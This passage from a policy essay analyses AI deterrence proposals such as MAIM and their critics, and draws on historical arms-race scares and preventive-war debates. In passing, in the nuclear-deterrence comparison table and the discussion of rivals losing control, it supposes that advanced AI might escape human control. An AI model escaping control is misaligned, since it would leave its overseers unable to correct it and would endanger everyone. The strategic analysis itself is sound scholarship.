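4. Physical attack on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The lower rungs of the ladder are sabotage and the upper two are preventive attack. To keep states near the bottom, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments discuss the ladder openly, build data centres far from cities, and develop ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. In the longer run, they want inspections that AI systems could help carry out.

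Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the theory and answer its critics. They start with the commitment problem. They write that an American promise to use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They also think sabotage is currently feasible, because the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and most laboratories have poor security. Other states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

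Fear of eclipse is only one of the motives these theories describe. A rival that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, including its own allies, so a government might sabotage a foreign project even if it expected any lead to be temporary.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published an early critique of MAIM. Mazarr restates their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat is not credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could block the attack, so a state could defend itself against MAIM by moving fast.

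The two sides have different tasks in mind. Destroying a country's whole AI sector would take a large war, but stopping one training run might take only a piece of malware. But a smaller attack achieves less. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that the victim could rebuild its data centres or move the work elsewhere. It might also spread the work across many sites or protect it underground. Sabotage would then delay the victim, and the saboteur would have to keep repeating it after the victim was on guard.

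Rehman and his co-authors also objected that a state would lose about as much by halting its programme as by having a rival wreck it. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and the programme costs 10. If sabotage succeeds with probability s, racing is worth 100(1 − s) − 10 on average. Halting is worth 0, so the threat of sabotage deters the state only if s is above 90 percent. If superintelligence is worth 1,000, s must be above 99 percent. The belief that the winner will gain enormous power makes rivals desperate to stop a project, but it also makes the state running the project harder to deter.

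Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because the threat would force it to spend money on protection and make especially dangerous methods less attractive than safer ones. They mainly want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. Deterrence is easier when a state has a slower alternative. If development without a recursion is worth 50, a 40 percent chance of successful sabotage is enough to make a state choose the slower option. MAIM therefore looks more promising for steering AI development than for stopping it, though a state must still believe that its rivals will let the slower programme continue.

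A state considering sabotage can also be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese attack on an American AI project could carry a risk of nuclear war. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to defend MAIM. They argue that a vague threat can deter, because the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But if a vague threat protects the power grid, it may also deter sabotage of data centres.

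### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and check whether MAIM has each of them.

| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM, according to Wildeford and Delaney |
|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | Missing: AI improves in small steps |
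| The victim can see the attack coming | Missing: states may hide projects, and outsiders may misjudge the danger |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing: AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The victim can still retaliate after a first strike | Uncertain |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain: sabotage may fail or cause only a delay |
| Nuclear weapons do not act on their own | Uncertain: advanced AI might escape control |
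| Both sides understand how deterrence works | Missing so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this comparison is irrelevant because MAIM does not rely on retaliation. Under MAIM, a state would disrupt a threatening project before it succeeded, much as the United States has tried to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They argue that the prospect of losing a project could deter a state from pursuing it, even if that state could not identify the saboteur.

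This deals with the rows on retaliation and attribution reasonably well. It also confirms Mazarr's main worry. He argues that the Cold War was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a standing policy. And a victim that cannot identify the saboteur may blame the wrong country.

The reply does not help with red lines or visibility, and a state needs both even more if it means to act before an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that an intelligence recursion is definite enough to serve as a red line. Where governments still misunderstand each other, a small act of sabotage can warn a rival that it has gone too far. That would work only if the rival noticed the sabotage, knew or guessed who was responsible, and understood it as a warning instead of the start of a larger campaign. So attribution does matter for small acts of sabotage, at least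 when the saboteur wants to send a message.

Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, which would give rivals enough time to respond. If Abecassis is right, governments would need an earlier red line, and the earlier the line, the more ordinary research would cross it.

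### Acting on uncertain intelligence

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) refers to a 2023 article in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international halt to advanced AI development, enforced by airstrikes on data centres that violated it. Such enforcement depends on whether outsiders can detect a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it in time. In the AI Frontiers essay *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can.

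Like Kreps, Arnold thinks governments cannot judge AI progress well by counting hardware, because better algorithms are hard to detect. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025 when it released its R1 model, which it had built far more cheaply than leading American models. The United States could also overestimate China's progress if China bought a large stock of chips for a national cloud computing service and the United States mistook them for part of a superintelligence project.

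Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose one suspicious project in ten is a real bid, and an intelligence service correctly identifies 80 percent of the real bids and 80 percent of the harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, it would raise the alarm over 8 real bids and 18 harmless ones, so fewer than one warning in three would be right. A government that expected a rival's lead to be brief would probably wait for better evidence. One that feared permanent eclipse might attack or sabotage the project on weaker evidence, because it would have no later chance to recover if it missed a real bid.

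Spying could also make matters worse, according to Arnold's AI Frontiers essay. A spy who can see how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably steal the means to get there, so the rival has good reason to treat the monitoring on which MAIM depends as an attack. Each state could also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced than it is. China would be able to monitor American progress more easily than the United States could monitor China's, because American laboratories have weak security and the Chinese state can watch its own researchers more closely.

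Rehman and his co-authors feared that governments in this position would study each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the danger but deny that MAIM creates it. They argue that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early attacks in any race for superintelligence, and that MAIM at least gives states reasons to talk, allow inspections and start with mild measures. Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might go straight to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

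This defence is strongest if governments will plan sabotage regardless of advice, because an agreed escalation ladder could then keep them from starting with missiles. If they are not already considering sabotage, adopting MAIM could lead them to start. In 2026, Mazarr judged that neither the American nor the Chinese government was yet behaving as the theory predicts. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts did not see a severe strategic disadvantage approaching.

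### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

A government that wants to prevent an attack on its AI programme can make the attack less likely to succeed, make its consequences worse for the attacker, or make peace more attractive. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, treats these as three strategies that states can combine. Deterrence depends on what leaders believe, so a strategy fails if the potential attacker doesn't notice it or draws the wrong conclusion from it.

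In a "protect and preempt" strategy, protecting means concealing facilities, strengthening their defences, spreading work across several sites and preparing to repair damage. These measures do not depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat. But a government has to pay for them in advance, and they may slow its own AI research. A partial defence may also achieve little, because the attacker can target whatever is left exposed. Protection deters best when attacks are expensive, since a hack that costs almost nothing may be worth trying even at very long odds. Preempting means damaging the other side's ability to attack before it strikes, which could start the war the government wants to avoid.

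"Threaten and respond" relies on retaliation. The threat of an equal attack on the attacker's AI industry may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it could be glad to see both programmes destroyed. Mueller thinks American nuclear and conventional forces probably do a lot to discourage a large attack on American infrastructure, and that China's forces do the same for China. Neither country's forces are much use against a small attack that the attacker can deny. Governments can make their threats more believable by placing facilities near civilian populations, because an attack there would look more likely to escalate. MAIM instead calls for remote data centres that a rival could attack without killing many people.

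"Reassure and reward" aims to make peace more attractive to a rival. A desperate government may choose a war it expects to go badly if it expects peace to be worse, as Japan did in 1941. Mueller suggests technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, or openness about American intentions, and he mentions the idea of deliberately leaving American AI facilities open to attack. The commitment problem limits all of these measures, because a state can break off an exchange or change its intentions once it is stronger. Mueller therefore recommends rewards that continue only while both sides behave well, in agreements that give neither much to gain by cheating. Leaving facilities vulnerable reassures a rival only if the rival thinks it will still be able to do enough damage to prevent abuse.

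The strategies can also undermine one another. A state cannot protect its data centres as fully as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion, but it makes the rival more capable. Some measures avoid these conflicts. Tracing cyberattacks to their source makes retaliation more credible without threatening anyone who does not attack, and spare capacity helps a country recover without giving it much new power to harm others. Mueller also advises a leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI in front of a nervous rival. Even if the American government followed this advice, it might have little effect, because AI companies are more prominent voices on the subject and want to impress investors.

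### Resilience and the Rideout strategy

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, uses several of the same tools. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI programmes, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society for AI-related attacks and accidents. Mazarr admits that the promises would not be enough on their own because the two countries trust each other too little.

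Mazarr is optimistic mainly because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, with further delays while people test discoveries and build products. In the bargaining model, a state has less reason to attack if it is falling behind gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja think an intelligence explosion is more plausible. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold, if one appeared, could change how governments behave.

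Frelinger and Mueller designed the AGI Rideout strategy to avoid depending on this forecast. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons as they appeared, rather than trying to win the race or limit its speed. The aim is to avoid disaster on any path to AGI and keep the country's options open afterwards. They take inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

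In the bargaining model, Rideout raises the American p2. A government that expects to be able to defend itself after a rival reaches AGI has less reason to attack beforehand, and a resilient AI industry makes a rival's attack less likely to succeed if the rival strikes first. The same measures do little to improve China's prospects if the United States reaches AGI first, and may even worsen them by removing sabotage as a last resort. China's motive for preventive attack would weaken only if it had a rideout strategy of its own or reassurance it could believe.

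## Past technology races and the beliefs behind them

Modelers have to assume what governments believe, but historians can sometimes find out once secret files are opened. In each of three races before AI, officials feared that a rival was about to pull ahead, but the rival was much less of a threat than they thought. The cases test whether that fear led to acceleration, and building extra ships or missiles is not enough to count as acceleration.

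### The dreadnought race

HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, carried so many heavy guns that it made older battleships nearly obsolete. Most of those older ships were British, so a rival could now compete from a more even start.

Germany had begun competing before then, out of ambition rather than fear of eclipse. *The Making of a Naval Race*, by the historian Dirk Bönker in 1914-1918-online, traces the German programme to the desire to become a world power. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which would have a real chance against the British in the North Sea and so make Britain treat Germany as an equal. Germany planned three large ships a year from 1906 and four a year from 1908.

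For a long time this did not frighten the British Admiralty, because British yards could build faster than anyone else's. If a rival started extra ships, Britain could start more and still finish first. Seligmann, in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, describes how that confidence disappeared. By July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Edmond Slade, thought that Germany would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty put Britain's own maximum at six. If Slade was right, Britain might never recover from a German lead, which is the closest this story comes to fear of eclipse.

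Germany's capacity to build battleships did not cause panic by itself. The trigger was a Berlin newspaper's report in October 1908 that Germany had already ordered two battleships it was not due to order until the following April. The British naval attaché confirmed the report. Trevor Dawson, a director of the arms firm Vickers who gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, went to a shipyard in Danzig to check. When the yard refused to let him in, he walked out onto the ice in front of it and saw the keel of a large battleship that the yard should not have started yet.

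The Admiralty first expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, then raised its estimate to 17 and thought 21 possible, against 18 for Britain. In 1909, amid a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government agreed to build eight, having ordered two the year before. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

The reports from Germany were accurate, but the Admiralty drew the wrong conclusion from them. Tirpitz admitted in March 1909 that he had promised two contracts early, but said he had done so to get a better price and the ships would not be finished early. This was true. German yards took 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, partly because armour plate arrived late. The previous attaché, Philip Dumas, later recalled telling the Admiralty in August 1908 that the yards only wanted to keep their workers busy during a slump.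 A letter that the First Sea Lord, John Fisher, wrote ten days after their meeting supports his recollection. The Admiralty set this harmless explanation aside because Fisher thought Britain needed "a large margin against lying".

Germans in turn feared that the Royal Navy would attack their fleet without warning before it grew too strong. Britain had done something similar in 1807, when it bombarded neutral Copenhagen and carried off the Danish fleet. Bönker treats the German and British fears as part of the same mutual suspicion. No such attack came, and the fear gave Germany little reason to build less, because Tirpitz had designed the fleet as a deterrent.

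The race then wound down because Germany could not afford it. Britain raised new taxes and kept building, while the German government struggled to find the money and faced growing calls to put the army first. Talks, including the British war minister's visit to Berlin in February 1912, failed because neither side would accept an agreement that left it worse off. In 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction, compared with Germany's 26.

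Losing the race deepened a panic among German elites about their country's future as a world power. Bönker considers that panic a necessary condition for the risks Germany took in July 1914, but does not think the race caused the decision for war. If the panic was necessary, fear of eclipse did more harm in Germany, which had lost the race, than in the country that had feared losing it.

Some historians of the Royal Navy play down the Anglo-German naval race, since British planners worried more about France and Russia until well after 1906. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* (2016) argues that the race was real. Britain's response still fits the strict definition of acceleration poorly. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Parliament approved four of the eight ships on the understanding that it would cancel them if Germany agreed to negotiate.

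### The atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, and physicists who had fled to the United States knew how good their former colleagues were. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many of them thought Germany might be two years ahead in developing a bomb. President Roosevelt approved an American programme in October 1941. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran a major part of it, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before American bombs were expected to be ready.

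Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. Compton had assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones and had started earlier. The warning also suited him because he wanted his own programme to move faster, though Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine.

Unlike fear of eclipse, the fear of a German atomic bomb did not depend on Germany keeping a lasting lead. Daniel Ellsberg, an American nuclear planner, later wrote that atomic scientists dreaded even a temporary German monopoly, because a few months with the bomb might have been enough for Hitler to win the war.

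In the same month as Compton's memo, the German leadership decided against a large bomb programme. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) gives the reasons. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. In August 1945, captured German physicists reacted to the news of Hiroshima with disbelief. A transcript in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) records Werner Heisenberg, the best known of them, suggesting that some American dilettante had bluffed the authorities.

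The United States and Germany make a useful comparison because their scientists knew roughly the same things until 1942. As the claim about eclipse predicts, the Americans feared the rival programme and rushed their own, while the Germans did not fear it and kept theirs small. But Germany also had far fewer resources, and its government might have kept the programme small even if it had been afraid.

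The Americans were slow to learn that the German atomic bomb project was making little progress. British intelligence had concluded this by the end of 1943, partly because Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but wrote in January 1944 that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress in February that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race to them in the past tense.

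The clearest evidence came from Alsos, a mission of scientists and intelligence officers that followed the Allied armies into Europe. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading physicists at the university. The physicists would not talk, but according to HistoryNet he found a large collection of their papers. From documents, laboratories, interviews and tests of river water for radioactivity, he concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves seems to have remained unsure until the Allies seized the German scientists and their equipment in spring 1945.

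The project continued at full speed. Wellerstein names only one Los Alamos scientist who left once it was clear that there was no race, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat. By then the United States had spent heavily on the project (0.4 percent of national output in 1944) and was still fighting Japan. The bomb's first advocates had wanted it as a deterrent against Germany, but it became a weapon to use against a country with no bomb of its own. Fear of Germany therefore explains why the project started when it did, and on such a scale, much better than it explains why the project continued.

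The essay *Are you really in a race?* argues that the scientists' mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. Without the war, the cost would have been hard to justify, and without American secrets to steal, the Soviet Union could not have tested a bomb as early as 1949. Nobody can check this estimate, which assumes that no other motive would have produced a similar programme during the early Cold War. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also treats the race as a mistake, but grants that the scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew.

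### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced the first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Less than six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December American intelligence agencies wrote in the CIA's *SNIE 11-10-57* (1957) that the Soviet ICBM programme had "an extremely high priority" and might be a crash effort. American planners feared that Soviet missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States without a second-strike capability and open to Soviet attack or blackmail.

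*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, compares the official February 1960 forecast with the number of Soviet launchers that later analysis established.

| | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

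The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, which CIA analysts accepted as fact. There was already reason to doubt it, because the Soviets had carried out fewer test flights than a panel of American experts had expected. In the spring of 1960 a working group examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. Analysts calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, but nobody had seen any trace of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence must be missing the evidence, much as Groves had reasoned about the German bomb.

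According to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, President Eisenhower had stopped U-2 spy plane flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months, under pressure from Soviet complaints and hopes for arms control. He allowed them again as demands grew at home to settle whether the Soviets were ahead in missiles. On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, and a summit in Paris collapsed about two weeks later. Here fear of falling behind did lead a government to take a risk that damaged diplomacy, although it took that risk to find out whether the fear was justified.

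Corona, the first American spy satellite, returned usable photographs that August. In the spring of 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told his American and British handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. In September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25 (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian). They now believed that Soviet leaders had chosen to deploy only a few of their clumsy first ICBMs while they developed a better one. The Soviet Union did have some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, mostly aimed at Europe.

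Bird and Bird write that by then the United States had been ahead in ICBMs for some time, probably since 1959. After Sputnik it had started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for strategic attack, and it did not reverse them when it learned it was ahead. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had thought 20 to 40 long-range missiles would be enough. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, settled on a thousand of one type, the Minuteman. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, argued that planners had based the force on an exaggerated estimate and made it too large, but according to Weapons and Warfare he had little effect.

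The Soviet Union then built the large force that Americans had feared. The CIA's *Intentions and Capabilities* concedes that American forecasts in the 1960s underestimated how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. By October 1972 American intelligence put the Soviet total at more than 1,500 ICBM launchers. The American build-up may have helped cause the Soviet one, as the security dilemma would suggest. But according to the September 1961 estimate, Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred ICBMs all along, so some of the increase would probably have come anyway.

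### Budgets, contracts and votes

Each scare was useful to somebody, so officials may only have pretended to be afraid. The missile gap gives the best grounds for suspecting this. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, forecast the largest Soviet force, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, forecast the smallest. Even after the satellite photographs, the Air Force dissented from the September 1961 estimate and predicted about 250 launchers by mid-1963.

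Yet the Army and Navy also forecast too many Soviet launchers. In August 1960 they expected 200 by mid-1963, more than double the true figure, although a lower number would have served their interests better. Competition over budgets can explain why the forecasts differed so much, but not why all of them were too high. Secrecy, Khrushchev's boasts and a real Soviet success in testing explain that more easily.

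Seligmann makes a strong case that the Admiralty was sincere in 1909. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had spent his career trying to cut military spending, and the prime minister had appointed him largely for that reason. Yet he reversed his position and risked his career for the eight ships. The Admiralty also repeated its claims about early German contracts in internal documents four years later, when it had nobody to persuade. Most tellingly, ministers who opposed the extra ships gave way only after they had grudgingly accepted that the intelligence was reliable, so in this case a belief about the rival clearly changed the decision.

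Commercial interests also played a part. The Admiralty distrusted warnings from H. H. Mulliner, who managed a gun factory and would profit from a bigger navy. One officer asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". But the Admiralty trusted Dawson, whose firm also sold guns and warships, probably because he was a former naval officer. And if Dumas and Tirpitz were right that the yards needed work and the navy wanted a better price, business motives in Germany produced the evidence that frightened Britain.

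Electoral motives are easiest to see in the case of John F. Kennedy, who won the presidency in 1960. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes him saying, as a senator, that the United States was losing "the satellite missile race". Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, rejects the common story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he took office. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that he chose to believe the Air Force's numbers over other information he had received. Republicans later called the gap the "grand deception of the 1960 campaign", according to Time's *The Missile Gap Flap*.

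Kennedy's campaign cannot have caused programmes that began in 1957 and 1958. It could help explain why he did not cut them, since he had won office by warning of weakness and would have found it awkward to build fewer missiles. Similarly, Bönker describes how shipbuilders, newspapers, political parties and popular navy leagues kept up enthusiasm for warships even after Britain had won the naval race. Fear seems to have mattered most in overcoming opposition to a large programme, while interests did more to keep it going.

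### Whether a false belief can start a race

Each of the three fears had some basis in fact. Germany had ordered ships early, German scientists had discovered fission first, and the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM before the United States. In each case officials wrongly inferred from a real event that a programme existed, in a country they already considered an enemy or a likely one. Troeller writes in *Pre-War Era 1910-1914* that many people in Britain in 1909 thought the German navy was a sign of a plan to dominate Europe and even the world. The same shipyard reports about a friendly country would probably have caused little alarm.

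Given that hostility, a false belief was enough to make a state rush to develop a technology, even if its rival did not. Game theorists usually model races between two competitors who both want to win, but from 1942 the United States was the only country with a serious programme to build an atomic bomb.

*Are you really in a race?* gives two more examples. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, and the United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500. The Soviet Union built only 93 M-4s, the bombers at the centre of the scare. In the 1970s the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly because it assumed the United States was secretly breaking the treaty banning such weapons.

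These examples do not show how often false fears cause races, because writers chose them as cases where false fears did. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it needed only four years after the war.

### Whether correcting the belief stops it

A frightened government accepts a correction about its rival only from a source it trusts. Admiral Tirpitz told the truth about when German battleships would be delivered, but the British Admiralty did not believe him. When President Nixon publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union assumed he was lying. Photographs from America's own satellites showed everyone except the Air Force, within about a year, that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles.

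Evidence that a rival is behind also has to come early. By the time the Americans knew that Germany had no bomb and that the Soviets had few missiles, they had organisations, contracts and military plans that no longer depended on the original fear. The same evidence in 1942 or 1957 might have changed much more. Groves and the Air Force made it harder to get early by demanding proof that something did not exist, which ordinary spying could not supply.

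The correction of 1961 did have an effect outside the missile programme, because it exposed Khrushchev's bluff during a crisis over Berlin. If American leaders had believed the Soviets were superior, they might have made concessions or rash decisions. In October, Kennedy had the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, give a speech describing American nuclear strength. The president edited it line by line, according to Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*.

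News that reassures one government can alarm the other. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that Gilpatric's speech humiliated Khrushchev, prompted the largest nuclear test in history nine days later and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech, so the link between the two is weak. But Soviet leaders now knew that the United States was far ahead and was aware of its lead, which gave them a better reason to fear eclipse than the Americans had ever had.

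False beliefs about a rival's capabilities may be harder to correct reliably with AI than with missiles. Satellites ended Khrushchev's missile bluff, but AI capabilities, as Kreps points out, cannot be counted like missiles. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a country could fake progress in AI fairly easily, and that others might then spend heavily trying to match something that did not work.

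## When declining states attacked and when they held back

The dreadnought and missile scares led governments to build more weapons. In the race for the atomic bomb, the Allies also tried to wreck the rival programme. According to political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, British commandos tried and failed in 1942 to destroy a plant in German-occupied Norway that made heavy water, a material the German project needed. Bombers set production back by a few months in November 1943, and the next year saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water out of Norway.

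Attacking that plant was a fairly easy decision, because the Allies were already at war with Germany. A government at peace has more to lose by attacking. Several have expected their position to get worse and considered using force first. Some attacked and others held back, and comparing them is more informative than studying only the wars. These cases are an imperfect match for fear of eclipse, because most of these governments were still ahead of the rival they feared and worried about losing an advantage.

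### Germany before 1914 and the United States after 1945

In 1914 Germany had probably the best army in Europe, but its generals thought Russia would soon be too strong to beat. Russia had more than twice as many people and was recovering from its defeat by Japan in 1905. It planned to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917, and French loans were paying for railways that would bring troops to the German border faster. Germany's war plan relied on defeating France before Russia was ready, so those railways could make the plan useless.

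Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". The foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, later recalled that Moltke had urged him in the spring of 1914 to bring about a preventive war, because Russia would finish rearming in two or three years. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted privately before the war ended that it had been a preventive war "in a certain sense".

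In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power expects a steep decline that it cannot reverse. On this reading, German leaders wanted a continental war in July 1914 and steered the crisis so that Russia would mobilise first and take the blame. Copeland holds that Bethmann Hollweg's last-minute appeals to Austria for restraint were mostly for show.

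Many historians disagree with Copeland. Fritz Fischer thought that German leaders were willing to start a war, but more out of ambition for world power than fear. Konrad Jarausch argued that Bethmann Hollweg knowingly risked a bigger war in the hope that Austria could beat Serbia quickly while the other powers stayed out. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility across several governments. Fear of Russia still has an important role in Jarausch's account, since a chancellor who expected time to favour Germany would have had less reason to gamble. But Copeland makes the stronger claim that German leaders chose war, and his evidence includes recollections that Jagow wrote down after Germany had lost.

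Germany had also passed up earlier chances, so a good opportunity was evidently not enough by itself to make it attack. In 1887 Otto von Bismarck, then chancellor, refused to let his generals attack Russia before it grew stronger. In 1905 Germany would have had much better odds than in 1914, because Russia had just lost a war, faced a revolution at home and could have done little to help France. Copeland could reply that Russia's rise looked less frightening in 1905. The bargaining model supports that reply, because in it a state attacks when it expects its chances to fall sharply.

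The United States faced a similar prospect after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs and knew its monopoly would not last. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any country's capacity to make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, months or years earlier than most forecasters had expected. A year later the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly proposed starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up the Soviet bomb facilities in a week if ordered to. The Truman administration disowned Matthews's speech, and the Air Force suspended Anderson.

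The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in a 1988–89 article, *A "Wasting Asset"*, that many senior people took the idea of preventive war seriously. In a 1953 memo to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment. The following year his administration formally ruled out preventive war.

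The main practical objection to a preventive attack on the Soviet Union was that it might not work. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them to Soviet targets. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or by smuggling a bomb into a harbour. Yet a military committee had reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the country, and American planners expected the Soviet army to respond by overrunning much of Western Europe. Truman also raised a moral objection, telling Americans in September 1950 that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

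American officials acted on their fear by speeding up their own programme. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, against the advice of his leading scientific advisers. Two of them wanted first to propose that all countries renounce the bomb. The decision fits the strict definition of acceleration because the government gave up this chance for diplomacy. But a government that expects to become stronger has a reason to wait. Trachtenberg found that American policy was most cautious in the early 1950s, when officials considered their forces weak, and became bolder once rearmament had taken effect.

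Both governments thought they had only a few years before their rival became much more dangerous. Moltke expected Russia to complete its military buildup by about 1917, and NSC-68, an American policy review of April 1950, treated 1954 as the year by which the Soviet Union could do the United States terrible damage. But Moltke thought Germany could still more or less win in 1914, while American planners could not see how to win quickly in 1950.

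### China's bomb

Mao Zedong ordered a nuclear weapons programme in January 1955. An adviser to President Kennedy recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s". In January 1963 Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president would find a nuclear-armed China "intolerable".

Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified files to trace how far US planning against China's nuclear program went. Bundy had claimed in the 1980s that it was only talk. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests, including sabotage by agents from Taiwan, a blockade, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. They doubted that open force was realistic if the United States acted alone, because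 China might retaliate and the fighting might spread. They thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly gave in on the issue.

Kennedy therefore tried to recruit the Soviet Union. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, and told Harriman that China would become more restrained once it had nuclear weapons, since countries without them shouted the loudest.

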